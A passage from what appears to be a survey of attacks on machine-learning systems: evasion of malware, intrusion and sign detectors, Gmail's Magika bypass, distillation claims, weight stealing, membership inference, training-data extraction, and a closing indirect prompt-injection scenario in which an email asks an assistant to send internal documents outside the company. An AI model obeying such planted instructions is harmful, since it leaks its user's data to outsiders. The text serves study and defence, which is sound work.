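The model receives the numbers x = φ(z), where z is an object such as a payment or a program and φ is the software that turns it into features. An attacker with the weights can compute a change δ that would fool the model, but must then produce a real object whose features are x + δ. This is easy for a digital photograph, because the numbers are the pixels. There is usually no way to work backwards from features to a program, since many programs share the same features and some combinations of features fit no program that runs.

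*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sorts the constraints on real objects into four kinds. The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code to a program but not removing any. The object must keep its function, so malware must still do its damage. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing, such as the compression of a picture or the removal of unused code. One earlier attack on Android malware detectors failed to meet this last constraint because it added entries to the file in which an app lists its permissions, and a defender could remove them by looking for permissions the app never uses.

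Meeting the constraints usually changes other numbers as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. If T stands for the changes the attacker makes to the object, the model receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

The attacker chose δ to lower the score, but the side effect η can raise or lower it. Suppose the fraud detector gives a thief's payment 70 points and the company refuses anything above 60. Of those points, 25 come from the thief having made several payments from one phone in the past hour. Switching to another phone removes the 25 points but adds 20 because the company has never seen that phone, so the payment scores 65 and the company still refuses it. If the thief borrows a regular customer's phone instead, the side effect might be −5, and the payment passes with 40.

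A real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the model's feature values would fool it. Such a change guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, which is nearly true for pixels but not for payments. Fooling the model by changing feature values alone therefore shows that a real attack might exist, but someone still has to find one.

### Programs that meet the constraints automatically

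Pierazzi and colleagues then showed that software can automate the search. They gave their attacker perfect knowledge of two detectors of Android malware, DREBIN and a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Their program took working code from harmless apps and inserted it into malicious ones so that the added code never ran. The team trained and tested the detectors on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and attacked only malware that the detectors had caught, 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM.

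Every app that the program managed to build got past the detector, but the attack did not work on all malware because the underlying code-analysis tool crashed on some apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features than DREBIN did, but the finished apps were about as large and complex as those that fooled DREBIN. A defence that looks strong when researchers count changed features may therefore add little to the attacker's work.

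The detectors in this experiment worked alone and examined the code without running it. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) ran a test closer to the conditions of real products. They added new sections containing content from harmless programs to the ransomware Petya, without affecting how it runs. They designed the changes against a decision-tree model on their own computer, then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial products. The number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40.

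Of the 59 products, 19 missed the file. If all 59 were equally common, the attack would get past the scan for about a third of victims. But this was one piece of malware, and the products only scanned it, so some of them might have stopped it once it began to run. The result still shows that an attack built on a substitute model can evade products whose workings the attacker doesn't know, even when the file has to satisfy strict format rules.

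### Rules, second detectors and analysts

A fixed rule applies regardless of the model's score. If the payments company refuses a card after five attempts in a day, no change to the sixth payment will get it through, however low its fraud score. The thief has to stay within the limit or use another card.

A second detector helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose an attack gets past one detector 90% of the time and past another 30% of the time, and either can refuse a payment. If the failures are independent, 27% of attacks get past both. If every payment that gets past the second also gets past the first, the figure is 30%, and the first detector stops nothing that the second would miss. The figure can't be lower than 20%, because the first detector stops only 10% of the attacks. A second detector trained on the same data as the first may add very little, because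 the two may fail on the same inputs.

Analysts can check things that no detector receives, for instance by telephoning the cardholder, but they can look at only a few payments. If the company sends them every payment with a score between 40 and 60, an attack that lowers a score from 83 to 58 still goes to an analyst. An attacker with a good copy of the model can avoid this by continuing until the score is very low. Pierazzi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a detector of malicious apps. One stopped as soon as the detector changed its answer, and the other continued until the app scored like an ordinary harmless app. Both always evaded the detector, but checking doubtful cases by hand would have caught only the first.

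The company could have its analysts review payments with a wider range of scores. But if that range contains 1% of a million monthly payments and each check takes three minutes, the reviews will take 500 hours a month. And a thief who can keep a payment's score outside the range will still avoid review.

### An intrusion detector that gives outsiders no answers

A network intrusion detection system watches an organisation's traffic and alerts staff to suspected attacks. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reviewed research published since 2022 and drew an attack tree to find out what evading such a system would take. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks a goal down into the conditions an attacker must meet.

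Most research on these systems assumes the attacker changes the model's input features, but an outsider can't reach these because they exist only inside the organisation's system. An outsider can change packets, the small units in which computers send data, but with much less freedom than someone altering a photograph. Some features are flags that can only be 0 or 1, and others describe the victim's replies, which the attacker does not send. Many features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't simply make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. If a change leaves a packet's header wrong, the receiving computer discards the packet.

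Some papers assume that the attacker has broken in and can read the detector's alerts, which normally go only to the organisation's staff. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that someone with so much control could keep trying changes until one worked, without needing gradients.

Researchers have found three approaches that an outsider might manage, each with a drawback. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the detector, but these changes can make the traffic easier to detect. Ennaji and colleagues inferred the detector's behaviour from response times and processor load, which also vary for unrelated reasons and take a long time to observe. Debicha and colleagues trained a substitute model on traffic that infected computers could record, but they gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

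Gradient attacks on these systems can therefore fairly be called "impractical", but the word fits evasion in general less well. Blind padding takes almost no effort, and an attacker who controls many infected computers can tolerate most attempts failing. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves say that all three approaches could be dangerous.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same two researchers tested whether a plain detector could resist an attacker who knows everything and can change features directly, an assumption they call "intentionally generous". Across about 2,200 configurations, networks with fewer layers were harder to fool on average. Using fewer features generally helped too, although cutting them from 30 to 12 sometimes made the networks easier to fool. When attacks made large changes to the features, fewer than 30% of them fooled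 a network with one hidden layer and 30 features. More than half fooled deeper networks with all 123 features, even though the researchers had trained those networks on adversarial examples.

Part of the small network's advantage may come from weak attacks. The researchers attribute some of its resistance to gradient masking, which gives the attack less of a gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues had designed attacks that defeated several defences that obstructed the gradient, whereas this experiment used only three standard attacks. The comparison also favours the small network because an attacker who may move every feature by the same amount can change more in total with 123 features than with 30. The advice to drop features that add no accuracy is still sensible, since an attacker can't exploit a feature that the detector doesn't use.

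### Models that change before the attack arrives

An attacker's knowledge of a model goes out of date when the company retrains it. elShehaby and Matrawy measured this with three detectors they built and retrained daily on a public network-traffic dataset. They computed gradients from the first day's models, then used those gradients to attack the models from that day and the next two.

On the first day, the attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. One day later, accuracy was back above 90% for each, and it stayed there on the third day. Retraining had moved the boundary between harmless and malicious traffic, so the changes the attacker had computed for the old boundary no longer crossed the new one. The detectors had not learned to recognise the attack, because the new training data contained no attacked examples.

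The researchers suggest that a carefully computed change to an input may be little better than random noise against a model that keeps changing. Three days of data from one dataset are not enough to support that. The dataset's creators staged various attack scenarios, so one new day of data may have changed the models more than a day of ordinary traffic would. The researchers also point out that an update can make some previously safe inputs vulnerable.

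For the payments company, monthly retraining mainly limits how long stolen weights match the deployed model. A thief who copies the weights on the day they go live and needs 12 days to prepare an attack has about 18 days to use it before the model is replaced. A thief who needs six weeks will face the next model, on which the attack may or may not work. More frequent retraining shortens this period, but it also means that fraud no one has disputed enters the training data sooner, labelled as legitimate.

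### Road signs that a car remembers

Many new cars have a camera that reads road signs and shows them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool the system in one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues asked whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

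Researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years against three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that use stickers to stop a model from recognising a sign. The attacks' inventors had not released their code, but they advised the team on rebuilding the attacks. The team designed the stickers on two substitute models, then tried them on stop signs with two of the cars and on 25 mph signs with three. One car recognised both signs and was tested with each. The team drove each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model three times, at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park.

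Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked all three times. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The laboratory results also did not predict which attack would do best, since FTE had transferred most reliably between research models but failed on every car.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 30% of the time would fail every run about a third of the time, so some of the 28 combinations may work occasionally. But all 84 runs failed, which makes a high success rate across these cars very unlikely. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four.

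One likely reason for the failures is that three of the four cars remember where they have seen a sign. The team showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If there are m such moments and the attack works with probability x at each, independently of the others, then

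probability of hiding a sign = xᵐ

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker succeeds in hiding a sign 3% of the time and in faking one 97% of the time, because the system remembers signs it has already detected, whether they are real or fake.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of the first formula to recalculate how well the three attacks hide stop signs from research models. The last two columns of the table are for an attacker who has the model's weights.

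| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | White-box success, averaged over distance | White-box success if the car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ shows why the average success rate is misleading. Its stickers hid the sign almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that remembers signs would nearly always detect it eventually. SIB's transfer success rate, recalculated in the same way, was 12.4% for the version that hides signs and 64.2% for the version that fakes them.

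Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and two attacks succeeded against a car that had it. The formula also assumes that each moment is independent. Stickers that work at one moment will probably work at the next, so the formula may understate how often hiding succeeds.

The team's definition of success also excludes some attacks that could be dangerous for a car that brakes on its own. The team counted an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any time before passing it. At 30 mph, a car that first recognises the sign from 10 metres away reaches it in about three-quarters of a second, which is too little time for the car or its driver to stop.

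### The model that sorted Gmail's attachments

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive for Gmail. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware. One or more programs then identify the file's type, and a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner, examines the file closely. One of the identification programs is Magika, a neural network that Google also gives away as free software. It recognises many types more accurately than older tools, but its developers had said that they did not design it to resist attacks.

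If several scanners examine every file, an attacker has to fool all of them. Magika, however, determined which scanner received each file. An attacker who got Magika to misidentify a PDF no longer had to fool the PDF scanner, because the file went to a scanner for another file type.

The researchers suspected that Gmail used the published version of Magika. With the Gmail team's permission, they sent several files to their own accounts and found that Gmail behaved the same way as the published model. The production weights were identical to the published ones, so anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to part of Gmail's defences without stealing a password or querying the service.

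Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. The researchers used gradients to choose which of these bytes to change. They tested 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. At first they did not require the changed files to still work. Changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. Five bytes is about 0.3% of what Magika reads, which is in line with attacks on other kinds of model, though it is a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes.

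They then required the files to remain valid. For seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, they changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. They succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes and every time with more. The two tests used different sets of files, but the constraint evidently did little to hinder the attack. Most file formats have plenty of room for meaningless content, whereas a network packet has very little.

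These percentages measure how often Magika misidentified files, not how often malware reached an inbox. To demonstrate a complete attack, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not yet detect. To deliver it, they had to fool Magika and also get past older tools that identify file types and rules that depend on a file's name. The delivered file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have needed the recipient's help. The researchers checked that the malicious function still worked only for the files in this demonstration. The demonstration shows that malware could reach an inbox this way, but it gives no estimate of how often a criminal would have succeeded.

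### When the production model differs from the published one

Google could have stopped publishing Magika, but the researchers looked for a way to publish one model and run another. The simplest way is to train the same design again from a different random starting point. Changes of 10 bytes computed on one such model worked against another 35% of the time, whereas changes computed with the production weights worked on nearly every file.

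An attacker can recover much of the difference by using several substitutes at once. Success approached the white-box level as the number of substitutes grew. More than a third of the attacks also worked on a model trained from a different starting point, which has much in common with a model retrained on similar data. This suggests that some attacks can survive retraining, so the recovery that elShehaby and Matrawy saw after one day probably does not happen in every system.

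Other common defences did little better. When the production model read bytes from slightly different, secret positions, an attacker with enough substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Training on attacked files made small changes less effective, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered succeeded almost every time.

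The defence Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before passing them to the model. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each. The production model learns from files scrambled the same way, so it can still recognise their types. An attacker without the key does not know how changing a byte will alter the model's input. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the model relies on, but a single round left the model accurate enough to use and added less than a microsecond per file.

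To test this, the researchers gave the attacker 512 substitute models trained with other keys. Even this well-resourced attacker now had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. For someone who sends a million emails, 20% would be a high rate, although each file would still have to get past Gmail's other checks. Changing many bytes at random can also fool the defended model, and an attacker who can query it directly does better than one who relies on substitutes. The researchers said they wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of the system, which is a more modest aim than making the model secure.

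### What the case means for the three views of attackers

This case strongly supports planning for an attacker with full knowledge, since the attacker's copy of the model was exact. A white-box test before Gmail adopted Magika would have revealed the weakness. Yet the same test would reject the defence that Google deployed, because an attacker with the key and the weights can still defeat it. The key is a small secret in an otherwise public design, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, but it fits the principle only in part because replacing it means retraining the model. A worst-case test of Magika would also not have covered the other checks that an attachment has to pass.

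This case challenges those who judge attacks by the access and effort they require. Raff and colleagues had called white-box evasion "impractical" for an average company, but here the weights were publicly available. Their exception for detectors on customers' own computers could reasonably extend to published models. The case also weakens the argument that criminals have easier methods than computing gradients. Disguising malware well enough to fool a specialised scanner takes a lot of skilled work, whereas an attacker could automate the changes that misled Magika. However, the attackers were researchers, and they do not report any criminal use of the method. Their remedy is also based on effort, since it makes the attack harder without claiming to prevent it.

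Gmail's use of Magika fits what Evtimov and colleagues had found about flaws in the code that combines models. A wrong file type did harm because Gmail relied on it to choose a scanner. Gmail could perhaps have limited the damage without changing the model, for instance by sending a file to several scanners whenever its file-type tools disagreed, though this would have taken more computing. A company that focused on intruders and suppliers would have missed the problem, because stronger passwords and careful control of library versions would not have stopped an attacker who needed only a public download and an email account.

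## Copying models and inferring training data from answers

Anyone could download Magika's weights. Most companies keep their weights private and give users only the model's answers, but those answers can still reveal a lot. An outsider who collects enough of them may try to build a model that does the same job, work out some of the original's weights, or learn what its training data contained.

Copying a model's behaviour requires the least access. The attacker sends inputs, stores the answers and trains another model on the pairs. Plain text or a decision without probabilities is enough. Recovering the weights requires precise numbers, such as the probabilities behind each answer. To test whether a record was in the training data, the attacker needs the record and usually the probability that the model assigns to it. Extracting memorised text from a language model requires only the model's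 output, with no record to start from.

### Whether a copy is worth the trouble

Raff and colleagues doubt that many attackers would bother to copy a model, because the copy is at best as good as the original and always a version behind. They ask why a competitor wouldn't build its own. After OpenAI licensed a GPT model exclusively to Microsoft, open-source developers reproduced much of its capability within about a year and released the result for free. Raff and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Wallace, Stern and Song copied a commercial translation service for one pair of languages. To copy a service with 100 languages, a thief would have to repeat the attack for each of the 4,950 pairs and find real sentences to translate, at the risk of being sued.

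This argument assumes that the thief wants to offer the same product. A fraudster who copies the payments company's detector only wants something to practise on, so a rough copy may be enough. In one such case, among Raff and colleagues' own examples, the security firm Proofpoint's spam filter wrote metadata into the emails it checked, and the people who evaded the filter used that metadata to build a copycat model.

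A competitor may also want only a few of a model's skills, as the developers of large language models say happened to them.

### Training on a rival's answers

Training one model on another's answers is known as distillation. Let x be a prompt and y₁ … y_T the tokens of the stronger model's answer. The weaker model, with weights θ, learns by minimising

−Σ log q_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where q_θ is the probability it gives to each token. This is ordinary language-model training on text that another model wrote. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Written reasoning is particularly valuable, because an answer of "42" teaches the weaker model one token, while two pages of working teach it many steps.

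In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer and to grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grading can replace a reward model.

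Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a larger claim that Anthropic made against Alibaba in June. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusations to seven companies. The table lists the claims for which the numbers of exchanges and accounts are both known. The last column gives exchanges per account.

| Claim by Anthropic | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account |
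|---|---|---|---|
| February: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| June: Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| September: Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 |
| September: Moonshot AI, redirected customer requests over ten days | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| September: Zhipu, one operation over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |

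The two claims about Alibaba overlap in time but differ greatly in the number of accounts. The smaller number may cover only the busiest days, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives it alongside a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day. That would be about 860 exchanges a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. The February campaigns would have been harder to spot from any single account, because a busy programmer might well send 670 requests in a few weeks.

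According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot AI passed its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as its own model's. SenseTime needed no accounts because it bought records of Claude conversations from a data supplier, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Account checks cannot directly stop a company that buys records this way.

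If the claims are roughly right, Raff and colleagues' argument fails for this kind of thief. At an assumed five cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000, and 151 million about $7.6 million. These are small sums for a company that already trains large models and mainly lacks good examples of difficult work. It doesn't have to choose between stealing a model and building one, because the stolen answers help it build. It may not fall far behind either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But given these figures, few others seem likely to attempt this, so the argument may still hold for the average company Raff and colleagues had in mind.

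### What others have confirmed

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February account with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases other firms had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check the counts because Anthropic holds the logs. Counting is also difficult because one reseller's network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

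OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a US congressional committee. DeepSeek had still not responded publicly later that month, according to Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026). The three companies that Anthropic accused in February did not reply to Fox News before it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times in June and did not immediately answer Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

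In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, says that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Neither point settles whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

The nearest thing to independent confirmation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (under its other name, Z.AI) and StepFun. The first five are also among Anthropic's seven. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own evidence, and they mistakenly include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled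 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as groundless, according to unwire.hk.

Several parties therefore agree that distillation happened on a large scale, but the exact numbers come only from Anthropic. How much the accused companies gained is even less certain. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company could not quantify them precisely.

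The agencies advise developers to look for accounts that are active around the clock or that reach their usage limit as soon as they are created. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers can, without telling suspected copiers, give them answers with shallower reasoning or from a weaker model. An honest customer who runs automated jobs all night would also look suspicious, and might never learn why the answers had got worse.

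### One layer of the weights

A distilled model behaves like the original but has different weights. Before 2024, researchers had recovered the original weights mostly from small networks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two commercial models.

A language model first condenses a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p). Its last layer, a matrix W, turns these into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

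z = W g(p).

In many models, the width h is at most a few thousand, while the number of scores l may be 100,000, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose h is 2, l is 3, and the last layer turns the pair (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b). The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so all the outputs lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who notices this learns that the width is 2 without seeing a, b or the layer's weights W.

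The same method works for real models. The attacker collects the scores for n different prompts, with n greater than h, and puts them in a matrix Q. The rank of Q, which is the number of independent directions among the outputs, almost always equals h. Rounding obscures the rank slightly, so the attacker calculates the strength of each direction (its singular value) and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th singular value.

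The calculation also recovers the last layer W, but only as W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. An attacker cannot determine G from the outputs, because a model with last layer W·G and internal numbers G⁻¹g(p) gives the same scores as the original.

Commercial services did not show all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it let users add a bias to the score of any token. If the attacker adds a large bias B to token i, the token enters the top five. The attacker can then compare its log-probability yᵢ with that of the token R that is normally likeliest:

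z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B.

(The paper prints −B, evidently by mistake.) Each query reveals four scores this way. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 scores for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes a little over a million queries.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
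| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission, and it confirmed all five widths. The team extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

The attack recovers little of the model. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B holds about 7% of its weights, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath and no immediate practical use for the last layer itself. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis one layer down, where the shape of the outputs can reveal a narrow point in the network. This exposes part of the model's design but not its weights, whereas an intruder who can read a company's registry gets every weight at once.

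OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers contacted them, which made the attack impossible or more expensive. One remedy the paper suggests is to refuse queries that both set a bias and ask for log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A developer can also add fake dimensions to the last layer, so that the model looks wider than it is.

### Was this record in the training data?

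The simplest membership inference attack on a language model uses its loss on a text x of T tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it learns from, so an attacker guesses that a text with a low loss was in the training data. But a nursery rhyme or a standard licence has a low loss in almost any model. Better attacks correct for this, for instance by subtracting another model's loss on the same text.

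In 2024 Duan and colleagues tested five attacks of this kind in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They used open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so they knew which texts were members of the training set. In most settings the attacks did barely better than guessing. A model trained about once on each of a vast number of documents keeps little trace of most of them. Members and non-members are also hard to tell apart because a new article may quote many old ones. Duan and colleagues found that some earlier successes came from comparing old members with newer non-members. An attack can separate those by date and subject without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

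These attacks need little computing, and Duan and colleagues' results left open whether a more expensive one would work. The strongest attacks use shadow models, also called reference models. The attacker asks whether the target's loss better fits those trained with the record or those trained without it, using the ratio

p(loss | record included) / p(loss | record left out).

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues applied this attack to language models in 2025, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets*. They trained reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. Training from a different random start could have reversed many of the attack's verdicts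 on individual texts.

If the target cost $10 million to train, an attacker who needs a hundred reference models of the same size would have to spend $1 billion training them. Smaller reference models would be cheaper but probably less accurate. The attacker also needs data like the developer's and the target's loss on a chosen text, which can be calculated from the text's log-probabilities. OpenAI's interface once gave users the log-probabilities of their own prompts, but Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI removed the option.

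Even a fairly good membership inference attack flags mostly non-members if few of the candidate records were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 records, of which 1% were in the training data. The attack flags 1% of these members and 0.1% of non-members, so it is ten times as likely to flag a member. On average, it still flags 99 non-members and only 10 members.

| | Records | Flagged |
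|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 10 |
| Non-members | 99,000 | 99 |
| All | 100,000 | 109 |

Only 10 of the 109 flagged records, or about 9%, are members, and the attack misses the other 990 members. If half the records had been members, as researchers often arrange in their tests, about 91% of those flagged would have been. The attacker therefore needs a rough estimate of the proportion of members before they can interpret a positive result. A shop that already suspects one customer of having paid at a rival shop starts with better odds than someone checking a leaked list of names.

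### Text that the model repeats

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the model write out text it memorised from its training data, rather than testing whether a record they already have was in that data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, including some that contained people's names and contact details.

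Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data instead. For about $200 they obtained more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they identified by searching a large collection of web text. An attacker can check public text this way but would find it hard to confirm that a private document is genuine, although they could confirm a password by logging in with it.

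Extraction can succeed even though membership inference gives weak results, because membership tests usually measure how well an attack does on typical documents. An extractor can keep whatever the model has memorised, often text that occurred many times in the training data. Removing duplicates therefore helps, but a model can still memorise a text that occurred only once.

### What differential privacy guarantees

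Differential privacy sets an exact limit on the influence of any one record. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows and however much computing they have, which is rare among the defences in this field. It also caps membership inference directly:

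share of members flagged ≤ e^ε × share of non-members flagged + δ.

With ε = 1, an attack that flags 0.1% of non-members can flag at most about 0.27% of members. In the example above, fewer than 3% of the flagged records would be members. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the formula sets no useful limit here, although the attack may still do badly in practice.

To train a model this way, developers usually limit the length of each record's gradient, much as norm-bounding limits each phone's update in federated learning, then add random noise to the total. This takes extra computation and reduces accuracy, especially on rare cases. If the payments company has only five examples of a new kind of fraud, noise large enough to hide any one of them may also hide the pattern. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2025, has a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence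 of 1,024 tokens. Google described its abilities as similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Because the guarantee covers single sequences, a secret that appears in fifty of them has much less protection.

Raff and colleagues describe differential privacy as easy to add to an interface, where the company adds noise to the answers instead of during training. The privacy guarantee weakens with every answer. A thousand answers with ε = 0.01 each can add up to ε = 10, so the company must limit queries or add more noise.

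Differential privacy protects against attackers who infer training data but not against those who steal models, although the two threats are sometimes grouped together. It hides individual records while preserving the general patterns that make a model useful, and a competitor wants to copy those patterns.

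## When placing text where a language model will read it is enough

If a company uses a language model to read email, shared documents or web pages, outsiders can supply part of the model's input even when they can't query it or see its answers, because they write many of these texts. An engineer describing such a system in the survey by Grosse and colleagues might well have answered that third parties had no access, since nobody outside the company can query the model directly.

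Microsoft (2025) calls prompt injection of this kind indirect, because the attacker is not the model's user. The software joins the user's request and the outside material into one text, and the model may treat a sentence in the material as part of the request. A plain text file is enough to carry the instruction.

The usual threat-model labels are a poor fit for an attacker who places text where a language model will read it. Someone who emails an assistant's user may learn nothing unless the attack works, whereas a shopper learns whether a payment went through. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) compares the model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that has legitimate authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

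### From a planted sentence to a sent email

Suppose an analyst at the payments company has an assistant that can search the analyst's email and the company's shared documents, and can send replies. An outsider emails the analyst about a delivery and also asks whoever handles the message to reply with this week's canteen menu, which is an internal but hardly secret document. The outsider gets the menu only if four conditions hold.

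First, the assistant has to retrieve the message. It probably will if the analyst asks for a summary of messages about deliveries, but it would not read the message to answer a question about last month's fraud figures. The model must then follow the request. If it only reports that "the sender would like the canteen menu", it has behaved correctly and the attack fails. The assistant also needs access to the menu, which it has if it runs with the analyst's permissions. Finally, it needs a way to send the menu outside the company. An assistant that can send email without approval has one, but if it can only write drafts, the menu stays inside until the analyst sends the email.

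The chance of success is therefore

P = r × f × a × c,

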